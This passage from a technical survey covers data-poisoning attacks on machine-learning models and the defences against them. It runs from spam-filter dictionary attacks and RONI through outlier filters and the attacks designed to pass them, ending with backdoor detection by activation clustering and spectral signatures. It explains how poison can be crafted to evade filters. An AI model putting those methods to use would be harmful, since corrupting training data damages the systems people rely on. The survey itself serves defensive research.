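where p_S(w) is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word w, and p_H(w) is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter combines the scores of a message's most telling words and sorts the message into legitimate, spam or unsure.

In a dictionary attack, spam padded with tens of thousands of ordinary words raises the spam score of every word it contains. In an inbox of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a supplier's name that appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and two of the spam messages has a score of 0.09. After 101 dictionary messages are added, making up 1% of the inbox, its score is 0.83. The score of a very common word changes less, because far more honest messages than attack messages contain it, but a typical message also contains many less common words.

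Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. They also simulated an ideal attack containing every possible word. When the Usenet attack messages made up 2% of the messages, they added about 6.4 times as many words as the original inbox contained, so a limit on message length would be an obvious countermeasure. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust to such checks, and they chose not to study how attackers and defenders would keep adapting to each other.

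A focused attack targets one future message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff, and when the real bid arrives, SpamBayes files it as spam. The attacker needn't know the whole message. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

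### Reject On Negative Impact

The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures the harm that each message does. Barreno and colleagues gave the fuller version in 2010. It starts from mail that the defender already has and judges each new message, the candidate, before adding it to the training data:

1. Draw a small training set of 100 messages and a quiz set of another 100 from the existing mail.
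2. Train the spam filter on the small training set, and count how many quiz messages it classifies correctly.
3. Add the candidate, train again, and count again.
4. Repeat with other random draws, and average the change in the count. Call this average Δ.

Adding almost any message changes the count a little, so the defender needs to know how much change is ordinary. RONI finds out by putting a calibration set C of 50 existing messages through the same procedure. It rejects the candidate x if

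$$\Delta(x)<\operatorname*{median}_{c\in C}\Delta(c)-3\,\operatorname*{sd}_{c\in C}\Delta(c),$$

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the calibration values spread. RONI applies the rule separately to legitimate mail and to spam, and a failure on either leads to rejection.

One dictionary message does little harm in a training set of 10,000 messages, but it does obvious damage in a set of 100, where it makes up nearly 1% of the data. The first trial, in 2008, used training sets of only 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two numbers separated attack messages from ordinary spam perfectly.

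The larger trial used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% of which were attack messages. The figures for focused attacks cover only the messages the attacker was targeting.

| Attack at 1% contamination | Attack messages that RONI removed | Legitimate mail classified correctly, without → with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% → 95% |
| English dictionary | 100% | 66% → 95% |
| Usenet word list | 100% | 47% → 95% |
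| Every possible word | 100% | 4.6% → 95% |
| Focused, attacker guesses 10% of the words | 7% | 78% → 79% |
| Focused, attacker guesses all of the words | 25% | 0% → 21% |

RONI stopped the dictionary attacks completely. Every attack message lay more than five standard deviations from the median, and the filter's accuracy recovered to exactly the level it reaches when RONI cleans an inbox that nobody has attacked. RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 97% (98% elsewhere in the paper) to 95%, while accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%, probably because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. If the effects of non-attack messages followed a bell curve, only about one in 700 would fall more than three standard deviations below the middle. The higher actual rate of wrong rejections suggests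 that a fair number of these messages are very unusual, or that 50 calibration messages are too few to measure the spread well.

RONI is also slow. It trains the filter several times for every message, which made training about a hundred times slower in the group's unoptimized experiments. This is tolerable for a spam filter that learns by counting words, but infeasible for a neural network that takes weeks to train. Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they would look unlike the spam already in the training set and might resemble some legitimate mail. The filter would then learn more slowly about new spam.

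### What the quiz set leaves out

RONI mostly failed against focused attacks. Even when the attacker guessed every word and RONI removed a quarter of the attack messages, 79% of the targets were still classified as spam or unsure.

RONI detects dictionary attacks more easily than focused ones because it measures each candidate message's effect on a quiz set. A dictionary message makes the filter worse at classifying nearly all legitimate mail, so the damage shows up on any sample of that mail. A focused message is aimed at a single message that hasn't arrived yet. Unless some of the 100 quiz messages happen to share the rival bidder's name and products, the filter's quiz score barely changes and the candidate looks harmless. RONI caught more of the better-informed attacks because the more words the attacker guessed, the more the attack overlapped with the quiz messages.

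An impact test can detect only the harm that its quiz set is able to show.

A purchasing office that worries about losing bids could put old bids into the quiz set, which would give RONI a much better chance of noticing an attack on a new one. But the defender has to guess what the attacker is after and make sure the quiz set covers it. Backdoors are harder still to catch, because a quiz set drawn from ordinary data won't contain the trigger. An attacker could also try to stay below the threshold, perhaps by spreading the dictionary over many shorter messages so that each does only a little damage. Nelson and colleagues said that attacks with fewer words would probably be harder to detect, but they did not test this against RONI.

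Baracaldo and colleagues dealt with the problem of small individual effects by testing data in groups. Their method uses provenance records to sort the training points by source, such as the sensor that produced them, and then trains the model with and without each source's data. If the model does better on trusted data when trained without a source, the method discards all the data from that source. An attacker who controls a sensor is likely to have poisoned many of its readings, so testing them together makes the harm easier to detect. The method also retrains the model once per source rather than once per point.

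In one experiment, 200 of the 1,000 training points were poison, which cut the model's accuracy by about 20% when there was no defence. The group test needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence. With 280 trusted points, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained only on legitimate data, while a calibrated version of RONI with the same trusted data performed poorly. Group testing can also make bigger mistakes, because discarding an honest sensor loses all the data it contributed. With 50 points from each sensor and only a tenth of the sensors compromised, the model's accuracy was 83% with group testing, 86% with no defence and 89% with RONI.

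The test also weakened as poison became more common, and with 100 points per sensor it did not help once half the sensors were compromised. Removing one bad source makes little difference when many others push the model the same way. If an attacker adds 110 wrong labels to the input with 100 right ones, removing any single wrong label still leaves the wrong answer ahead, so a test that removes points one at a time and checks whether the prediction changes will flag none of them. RONI partly avoids this problem because it adds a candidate to a small set of existing mail instead of removing it from the full poisoned set, but that existing mail must be mostly clean.

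Baracaldo and colleagues also considered the case where there are no trusted data for the quiz, and their example shows how a poisoned quiz can mislead. They made 200 legitimate points and 30 poison points from one source and divided them at random between training and quiz. Removing the source from the training half moved the model's dividing line between the two classes from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. Yet the model's quiz score fell from 82% to 78%, because the quiz still contained poison points from the same source, and a correct model gets those wrong. When they also removed the source from the quiz, the score rose from 82% to 93%, showing that the source was harmful. A defender could not make that correction without a record of which source each point came from.

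### Estimating the impact without retraining

Most later work on impact tests has tried to avoid the cost of retraining. The usual tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and which estimates how a trained model would change if one training point were missing. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, write it as

$$\mathrm{IF}_i=H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i,\hat\theta).$$

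The gradient ∇ℓ measures how strongly point i pulls on the trained model's parameters. The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the total loss, or how firmly the training data hold the parameters in place. A strong pull on a loosely held parameter changes it a lot. The defender computes and inverts H once, then needs only one gradient for each training point. Multiplying IF_i by the gradient of the loss on a quiz set gives an estimate of what RONI would have measured, with no retraining.

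For the one-number model that predicts the mean of its data, the formula estimates that dropping point i changes θ̂ by (θ̂ − x_i)/n. The exact change is (θ̂ − x_i)/(n − 1). The estimate is slightly too small because H still includes point i's own curvature. With 100 points the error is 1%. But when a model has about as many parameters as training points, or more, a single point can supply most of the curvature in some direction, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

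Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by leaving point i out of the Hessian as well. For a broad family of simple models, this amounts to dividing the old estimate by 1 − h_i. Here h_i is the point's leverage, which measures how much of the curvature depends on that point. If h_i is 0.9, the ordinary estimate is only a tenth of the corrected one. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested both estimates on logistic regression, a simple classifier, with data from photographs, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, then retrained the model to measure the true effect. The corrected estimates were close to it, and the ordinary ones were usually too small.

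The correction matters for security because an attacker can pick points whose influence the ordinary formula underestimates. In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins took test images from a task of telling trucks from cars, added them to the training data with the wrong labels, and estimated how much removing each one would change the model's output for that same image. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the effect, and the corrected one came much closer. But the experiment measured influence on the image under attack. A defender who doesn't know which image that is would have to measure influence on something else, and the correction doesn't help them choose what.

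Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* Different influence methods often rank the same training points differently, and researchers have usually blamed the approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues eliminated approximation error by using a simple image classifier for which they could calculate the effects exactly, but the rankings still depended on what they measured. Ranking training points by their effect on the loss on a test image gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for a class. Removing a point and giving it extra weight also produced different orders. In experiments on mislabelled data and on large language models, the default measures could miss training examples that mattered for one particular behaviour, and a measure chosen to match the behaviour could find them.

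This is a more general form of the quiz-set problem, since RONI's quiz fixed both the inputs and the measure (the number of correct answers).

Recent filters for language models make this choice in different ways. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) defends models that summarize documents. It estimates each training example's influence on the loss over 1,000 clean documents and passes the most influential examples to a second filter that examines their meaning. For models with 400 million parameters, the influence estimates take less than an hour on one graphics processor, a big improvement on RONI's hundredfold slowdown. The method then pushes the finished model away from what it learned from the poison instead of retraining from scratch. But like RONI's quiz set, an average over ordinary clean documents would probably miss poison that affects only a few particular inputs.

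*IF-GUIDE* (2025) ran a preliminary test of a simple version of this idea, using prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour. It averaged each training example's influence over a set of toxic examples, removed the training examples with the most influence, and retrained a small language model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the training data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. The toxic text was scattered through a web collection rather than planted by an attacker, and a small, concentrated batch of poison might be easier to find. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the examples at the top of an influence ranking account for most of a behaviour.

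A filter's measure matches the harm most closely when it is built from examples of that harm. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) assumes that the defender already has samples of the unsafe behaviour. The method ranks the training examples by their influence on those samples, removes the top K, and retrains the model. The samples serve as a quiz set that covers exactly the harm in question, which RONI lacked against focused attacks. But someone must first have seen the model misbehave, or guessed correctly how it would, to collect them, so the approach suits tracing a known failure better than catching an attack that nobody has noticed.

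## Removing the points that look unusual

Impact tests are slow, and they work only if the quiz set covers the harm the attacker intends. Many defenders use a faster method, which discards training points that lie far from the others without measuring the harm they cause. In its usual form, this method needs no trusted data, no provenance records and no guess about the attacker's target.

There is a reasonable case for removing unusual points, which *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes from the attacker's side. Poison that looks like clean data shouldn't change the model much, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to use unusual points, which a filter can find. If this is right, a filter doesn't have to catch everything, because whatever gets through will do little damage. The defense therefore depends largely on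 how much damage a point can do while still looking ordinary.

### Five ways to measure "unusual"

An outlier filter scores every training point and discards those above a threshold. Defenders often set the threshold to remove a fixed share of each class, such as 5%. The feasible set F contains every point that would pass the filter. An attacker who knows the filter can choose any point in F, including points that nobody has ever produced.

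Koh and colleagues tested five filters. In the table, x is a point's input, y is its label, μ_y is the centre (the average input) of its class, and μ_{−y} is the centre of the other class.

| Filter | Score of the point (x, y) | Points it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | Points far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | Points far from their class centre, measured only along the line that joins the two centres |
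| Loss | Loss on (x, y) of a model trained on all the data | Points that this model fits badly |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | Isolated points |
| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | Length of the part of x that lies outside the data's main directions | Points that the main directions describe badly |

Suppose the task is to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, and each image is a list of 784 pixel brightnesses. The sphere filter averages all the images labelled "1" and discards any "1" that differs too much from that average. It counts every pixel equally, including irrelevant ones in the corners. The slab filter counts only the difference between the average 1 and the average 7, which is mostly the bar across the top, and discards a "1" whose brightness there is extreme. The loss filter does something similar, but uses a first round of training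 to determine which pixels matter.

The nearest-neighbour filter keeps an odd-looking 7 if a few other people write 7s the same way. The SVD filter finds a small set of patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce nearly all of the images. It then discards any image that those patterns reproduce poorly, which would presumably include a photograph of a cat.

### How much a sphere lets through

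Suppose an attacker adds 30 poison values to 1,000 clean values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that ε = 0.03. As before, the model is the mean of its data. Without a filter, the attacker can set all 30 values to 1,000 and move the mean by 30 × 1,000 / 1,030, or about 29.

A filter that discards every value more than 3 away from 0 removes about three clean values. The attacker's best remaining choice is to put all 30 poison values just inside the limit, which moves the mean by 30 × 3 / 1,030, or about 0.09. The mean of 1,000 clean values is typically off by about 0.03 by chance, so the remaining damage is small.

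Removing unusual points works much less well when each data point has many dimensions. Suppose each clean point is a list of 10,000 numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A clean point typically differs from the centre by about 1 in each dimension. The squares of these differences add up to about 10,000, so its distance from the centre is about √10,000 = 100. Nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre.

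A sphere filter therefore needs a radius of about 100. If the attacker puts all 30 poison points at that distance in the same direction, the mean moves by 30 × 100 / 1,030, or about 2.9. Chance alone would move the mean by only about 0.03 in any one direction picked in advance, so the attacker's shift is about 90 times larger. Tightening the filter doesn't help, because a radius of 98 would discard more than 99% of the clean points but force the attacker to move the poison points only 2% closer.

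Poisoned points don't have to look unusual in any single dimension. A point with the value 1 in all 10,000 dimensions is 100 from the centre, but only one standard deviation above average in each dimension. Thirty such points raise the mean by 0.03 in every dimension, no more than chance would. But chance raises some dimensions and lowers others, while the poison raises all of them, so its small shifts add up in a model that sums many dimensions.

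More generally, a sphere filter lets poison move the mean by up to about ε√d/(1+ε) in d dimensions. Koh and colleagues point out that the error of many traditional methods for resisting outliers also grows with √d, and real data can have far more than 10,000 dimensions. One of their text datasets has 89,527, one for each distinct word.

### A bound on the damage

Moving a mean with thirty points is one attack on one very simple model. Steinhardt and colleagues worked out a limit on the damage that any attack passing a given filter could do to a broad family of classifiers.

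Pick any parameter setting θ at all, without looking at the poison. Let θ̂ be the model that the defender ends up with after filtering and training. Then:

1. The total loss of θ̂ on the clean data and the surviving poison is at least its loss on the clean data alone, because a loss is never negative.
2. That total is no higher than the total for θ, because training chose θ̂ to make the total as small as possible.
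3. The loss of θ on each surviving poison point is no higher than its loss at the worst point in F, because the filter has removed everything outside F.

Putting these together, and dividing by the number of clean points n, gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\;\le\;U(\theta)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)}_{\text{loss on clean data}}+\;\varepsilon\,\underbrace{\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)}_{\text{worst loss inside }F}$$

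The poison doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds even for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Every θ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the θ that minimizes U(θ).

Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in F. With ε = 0.03, the trained model's average loss on the clean data cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. With a looser filter that allowed a loss of up to 20 in F, the limit would be 0.62. Steinhardt and colleagues used support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and are trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), with labels y of +1 and −1. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss. In the example, the error rate is therefore at most 8% with the tight filter and 62% with the loose one.

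The result is a certificate, a proven limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do, but it holds only approximately and under certain assumptions. One is that the model does about as well on new data as on its clean training data. Steinhardt and colleagues show that this is reasonable when there are plenty of data and the parameters cannot grow too large. Another is that the filter discards few clean points that matter, because the derivation assumes the defender trains on all of the clean data. A third is that training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss. This is realistic for support vector machines but not for neural networks, where an attacker might steer training towards a poor solution. The calculation also uses the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing a defence at the design stage,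 on data known to be clean.

Finding the best θ also yields an attack. The algorithm starts with some model, finds the point in F with the highest loss, adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and that point, and repeats. The points it finds make up a candidate attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the certificate allows, the defender knows that the certificate is about right and that no attack could do much more damage.

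Steinhardt and colleagues first considered a filter that combined the sphere and the slab and used the true class centres, which the attacker could not affect. This gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, so poison that defeats this filter would probably defeat a real one too.

The defense worked well on two image tasks. MNIST-1-7 involves telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and Dogfish involves telling photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, using 2,048 numbers that an existing neural network had calculated for each photograph. Even with 30% poison, none of the attacks tested pushed the error rate above 4% on either task, and the certificates ruled out error rates above 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

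On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews that the model sorts into positive and negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though every poison point had to pass a filter that knew the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions. Most of the 89,527 words have little to do with whether a review is positive, and they enlarge the feasible set F without moving the two classes further apart. This raises the worst loss inside F, which the bound depends on. There was also a large gap between the attack and the certificate on the text data, partly because the certificate allowed fractional word counts, which real reviews cannot have. The worst possible attack on IMDB might therefore have been much worse than the one they found.

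These filters were also rather strict. In the results Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate, each threshold sat at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone would discard 30% of honest points. This somewhat weakens the assumption that filtering has little downside for the defender.

### When the poison moves the filter

A filter that knows the true centres is a fixed filter, which poison cannot alter. In practice, a defender could build a fixed filter by accepting only documents made up of words on an approved list. But most outlier filters are data-dependent, meaning the defender calculates the centres, neighbours or main directions from the same data that the attacker has poisoned.

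The one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the defender discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and calculates both from all the data. With 30 poison values at 1,000, the mean is 29 and the standard deviation has swollen from 1 to about 168. The cut-off is then about 533, and the filter still removes the poison. With 112 poison values, the mean is about 101, the standard deviation is about 301, and the cut-off is just over 1,000. All the poison passes. It would pass at a million too, because the mean and standard deviation would grow along with it. (The median is much harder to drag around than the mean, which is why it plays a large part in robust learning.)

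Steinhardt and colleagues found the same weakness in the combined sphere and slab filter. When the defender estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error rate from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The poison shifted one of the estimated centres sideways. The slab filter measures distance along the line between the centres, so the slab turned with the line and let in points well outside the original feasible set, and the sphere alone did not stop them.

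This takes a lot of poison, though. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the defence on both image tasks, even with the estimated centres.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Few attackers control 30% of the training data, and the IMDB result covered only one kind of filter. In the 2018 paper, the same three researchers tested whether an attacker limited to 3% could beat a wider range of filters. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, but not which of five filters the defender would use, so a successful attack had to get past all of them. Each filter scored points using the poisoned data and discarded 5% of each class.

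Koh and colleagues describe earlier attacks as ineffective. Adding examples with the wrong labels did much less damage than the new attacks. A popular method repeatedly adjusts each poison point to increase the model's errors. Even after Koh and colleagues modified it to stay inside the sphere and the slab, it raised the error rate on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary emails, from 3% to no more than 10%. Their own attack from 2017, with some of the newer improvements, also reached 10% against the loss filter. "Ineffective" seems to understate the damage a little, since 10% is more than triple the original error rate. The filters seem to have stopped attacks that ignored them and limited the damage from attacks that partly accounted for them.

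The new attacks did much more damage. The table gives the results of the strongest attack on each task with 3% poison.

| Task | Training examples | Dimensions | Error rate on clean data | Error rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Barely changed |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

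Koh and colleagues judged each attack by its results against the filter that worked best on it. The fastest of their three attacks took 27 seconds on an ordinary processor to raise the error rate on the Enron data to 17%, so the computing power needed is unlikely to deter attackers.

Each filter failed because of something it assumed about poison.

The nearest-neighbour filter relies on poison points being isolated. Koh and colleagues put them close together, so each had several near neighbours and looked normal, however far the group was from the clean data. The SVD filter relies on the data's main directions coming from the clean data, but a tight group of poison points can create one of those directions. The loss filter relies on a model trained on all the data fitting the poison badly. When the poison points are all alike, fitting one means fitting all of them, so training strongly favours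 fitting them, and the filter then doesn't flag them.

Koh and colleagues proved that placing poison points close together doesn't make them less effective. The proof covers support vector machines and some similar classifiers with two classes, and a filter whose feasible set is fixed and convex. In this setting, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poison points can produce the same model with copies of just two, one from each class. Deleting duplicates wouldn't stop this, because the attacker could vary the copies slightly and keep them close together.

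The sphere and slab filters resist crowding better, because 3% poison can hardly move the class centres. The sphere filter assumes that a harmful point must be further from its centre than clean points are. This is false when clean points are also far from the centre, as in the 10,000-dimensional example. The slab filter assumes that harmful points deviate along the line between the centres, which leaves the attacker free to use every other direction. The attacks searched for the most damaging points within both filters' limits.

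Without the sphere filter, an attacker could do unlimited damage. The slab filter lowered the error rate by a few percentage points on every task that Koh and colleagues examined this way, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters made almost no difference.

The loss filter did better when the attacker was wrong about the defender's training method. If the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or trained with a single pass over the data, the attacks still worked against the other filters but did much less damage against this one. A defender can therefore benefit from keeping these details secret, though Koh and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by leaving a wider safety margin.

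In 2006, Barreno and colleagues recommended regularization as a defense against causative attacks, but its effects turned out to be mixed. With the sphere filter in place, stronger regularization generally raised the error rate under attack. A strongly regularized model has trouble fitting both the clean data and the poison, so it fits the clean data less well.

### Would a better outlier filter help?

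These filters may be too crude. The point with the value 1 in all 10,000 dimensions passes a sphere filter, but a good enough model of clean data might reject it.

Koh and colleagues conclude that outlier detection suits natural noise better than coordinated poison, and the example supports this. If the clean values in each dimension follow independent bell curves, the probability density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre. The poison point is as far from the centre as a typical clean point, so it has the same density, and even a filter that used the exact clean distribution would score it as ordinary. The sign of the attack is that 30 points all lean in the same direction, which a filter that scores points one at a time cannot detect.

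They also trace part of the problem to the hinge loss, which has no upper limit, so a few extreme points can outweigh many clean ones. The bound above would be much tighter if training minimized the number of errors instead. Each poison point can cause at most one error, so the worst loss inside F would be 1, and 3% poison could add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate on the clean training data. With the hinge loss, 3% poison added about 21 points to the error rate on the Enron test data. But minimizing the number of errors is computationally very hard in general, which is why people use substitutes such as the hinge loss.

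### Later filters and retests

One line of work still looks for isolated points but changes what the filter measures. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studied targeted clean-label attacks on neural image classifiers. It found that loss was a poor guide there too, because dropping the examples with the highest loss mostly removed clean images and left the damaging poison in place. It also found that only about 8% of the poison points were responsible for the attack's success when a network was trained from scratch.

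Those few points had unusual gradients, which pushed the model's parameters in different directions from the rest of their class and from one another. Yang and colleagues group examples with similar gradients during training and drop any example that ends up in a group by itself. They report that this greatly reduced the success of several leading attacks, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

This defence may avoid the weakness of the similar nearest-neighbour filter because Yang and colleagues' attacker can't place poison freely. Each poison image starts from a different clean image and can change only slightly, which they argue keeps the gradients of the effective points apart. If so, the defence depends on the limit on changes to each image. An attacker who could add arbitrary points, as in the Enron and IMDB experiments, might be able to crowd the gradients together as well.

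Outlier removal has also worked well against backdoors in image collections from the web. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested it on a poisoned set of images and captions. Removing the 10% of items whose representations looked most out of place and then retraining cut the success rate of most of the backdoors to under 1%, with no significant loss of performance on clean data. The result is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if it also held for backdoors designed to pass the outlier test. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) argues more broadly that many defences, including filters, work on the attacks they were designed for but fail on other kinds or on stronger versions.

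A later retest in a different setting produced worse results for the defender than Koh and colleagues' tests did. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class. One defence it tested was TRIM, which is related to the loss filter. TRIM repeatedly looks for the subset of the training data that a model can fit best, and trains only on that subset.

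Their attack weighs doing damage against staying close to the clean data, using a setting between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the model and the training data but not the defence. When the setting favoured damage alone, the poison points were obvious outliers, and in an artificial example TRIM removed them easily. When the poison stayed close to the clean data, TRIM discarded several genuine points and none of the poison, and its predictions were less accurate than those of a model with no defence.

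The same thing happened on real data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested left the model worse off than no defence. These attacks also do less damage to an unprotected model, so part of the harm comes from the defence itself, which removes good data and leaves the poison in. Even against attacks that did not try to be stealthy, some defences helped only when poison made up less than roughly 15% of the training data, and did harm above that. (The share is of all the training points, so 15% corresponds to an ε of about 0.18.) Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could control such large shares because factories often buy their sensors from only a few suppliers, and a flaw that lets an attacker into one sensor may let the attacker into all of them.

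BayesClean is a proposed filter that takes into account how uncertain the model's prediction is at each point. Unlike most other defences, it doesn't require the defender to know in advance how much of the data is poisoned. It reportedly does better than earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there is a lot of poison.

A defender can also base the filter on trusted data, so that poison can't shift it. Koh and colleagues call it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough. A small set may not represent all the legitimate data, and a defender with a large one could train on that instead. The trusted set also has to be very clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five representative defences of this type collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean examples were poisoned, and notes that checking examples by hand is unreliable for the kind of poison it studies.

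*SAGE* proposes giving the filter verified examples of poison as well as clean data, since investigations of past attacks produce both. Koh and colleagues had already objected to relying on past examples, because the next attacker's poison need not resemble the last one's.

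## Removing backdoors by looking at what a network has learned

Defenders often have neither trusted data nor verified examples of past poison. They can still defend against backdoors by examining the network trained on the suspect data. The network may process a poisoned image differently from a clean one even when it gives both the same label.

### What tests from outside miss

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one experiment the trigger was a single pixel, which they changed to grey in photographs of planes that they labelled "bird". Across eight attacks with 250 poison images each, the networks classified between 92% and 93% of ordinary test images correctly, as a clean network does, but gave the attacker's label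 to between 74% and 99.8% of images with the trigger.

The poison is also hard to find in the images themselves, because one grey pixel is a tiny change in photographs that differ in thousands of ways. When Tran and colleagues ran their filter on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect. Outlier filters on raw features face the same problem.

The grey pixel alone predicts the label "bird" almost perfectly, so training is likely to amplify its signal inside the network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the network labels a real bird "bird" because of its wings and beak, but labels a poisoned plane "bird" because it looks like a plane with a grey pixel. This difference should appear in the representations, the lists of numbers by which the network's inner layers encode each input.

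Most such filters therefore follow the same procedure. The defender trains the network once on all the data, records its representation of each training example, looks within each class for a group whose representations differ from the rest, deletes that group, and trains again. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues published one of the earliest filters of this kind, and it needed no trusted data:

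1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Split the examples by class, and compress each example's activations to ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
5. Decide which group, if either, is poison.

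The last step matters because k-means returns two groups even when a class is clean. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it labels that group. If the group contains stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed limits, a network that never saw them will mostly label them as stop signs. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples to which the new network assigned their given label by the number to which it assigned the most common other label, and treated a result below 1 as a sign of poison. Poisoned groups scored 0.13 or less in every case they list, and clean groups scored at least 3.5.

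They also tried two tests that take less computation. One checks whether the groups are very unequal in size, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly. The other uses the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate. Both worked poorly on a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned. The groups held 29% and 71% of the class, much like the most uneven split of a clean class, and the silhouette score was 0.09 with or without the poisoned images.

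With 10% poison in each class of handwritten digits, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when Chen and colleagues clustered the raw images. It found all the poison among the traffic signs and in a set of film reviews. It still worked when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, where k-means might have separated the digits from each other instead of separating out the poison. Instead of deleting the poison, they also tried relabelling it with its original class and continuing training. This took 14 passes over the repaired examples, compared with 80 over the full dataset.

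These were large amounts of poisoned data, between 10% and 33% of a class. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who cannot control training, but said the question needed more work.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues looked for a direction instead of a group. For each class, their filter takes the representation R(x_i) of every example, subtracts the class average R̂, and uses singular-value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

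$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poison images. The filter then removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. The defender then retrains the network from scratch. With a limit of 250, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

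One of the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated also uses singular-value decomposition, but in the opposite way. Poison that creates its own main direction passes that filter but gets a high spectral score.

The spectral score would expose all 30 of the points with the value 1 in each of the 10,000 dimensions, even though they passed the sphere filter. Together they make the data vary far more along their shared direction than along any other. They lie nearly 100 from the centre in that direction, while clean points typically lie about 1 from it.

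Tran and colleagues adapted the idea from algorithms that estimate a mean reliably from partly corrupted data, and they proved a condition under which it works. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of the clean and poison points in a class, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. In this formula, ε is the poison's share of all the points in the class. The score separates the groups if

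$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

"Separates" means that there is a cut-off with less than a fraction ε of the clean points above it and less than a fraction ε of the poison points below it.

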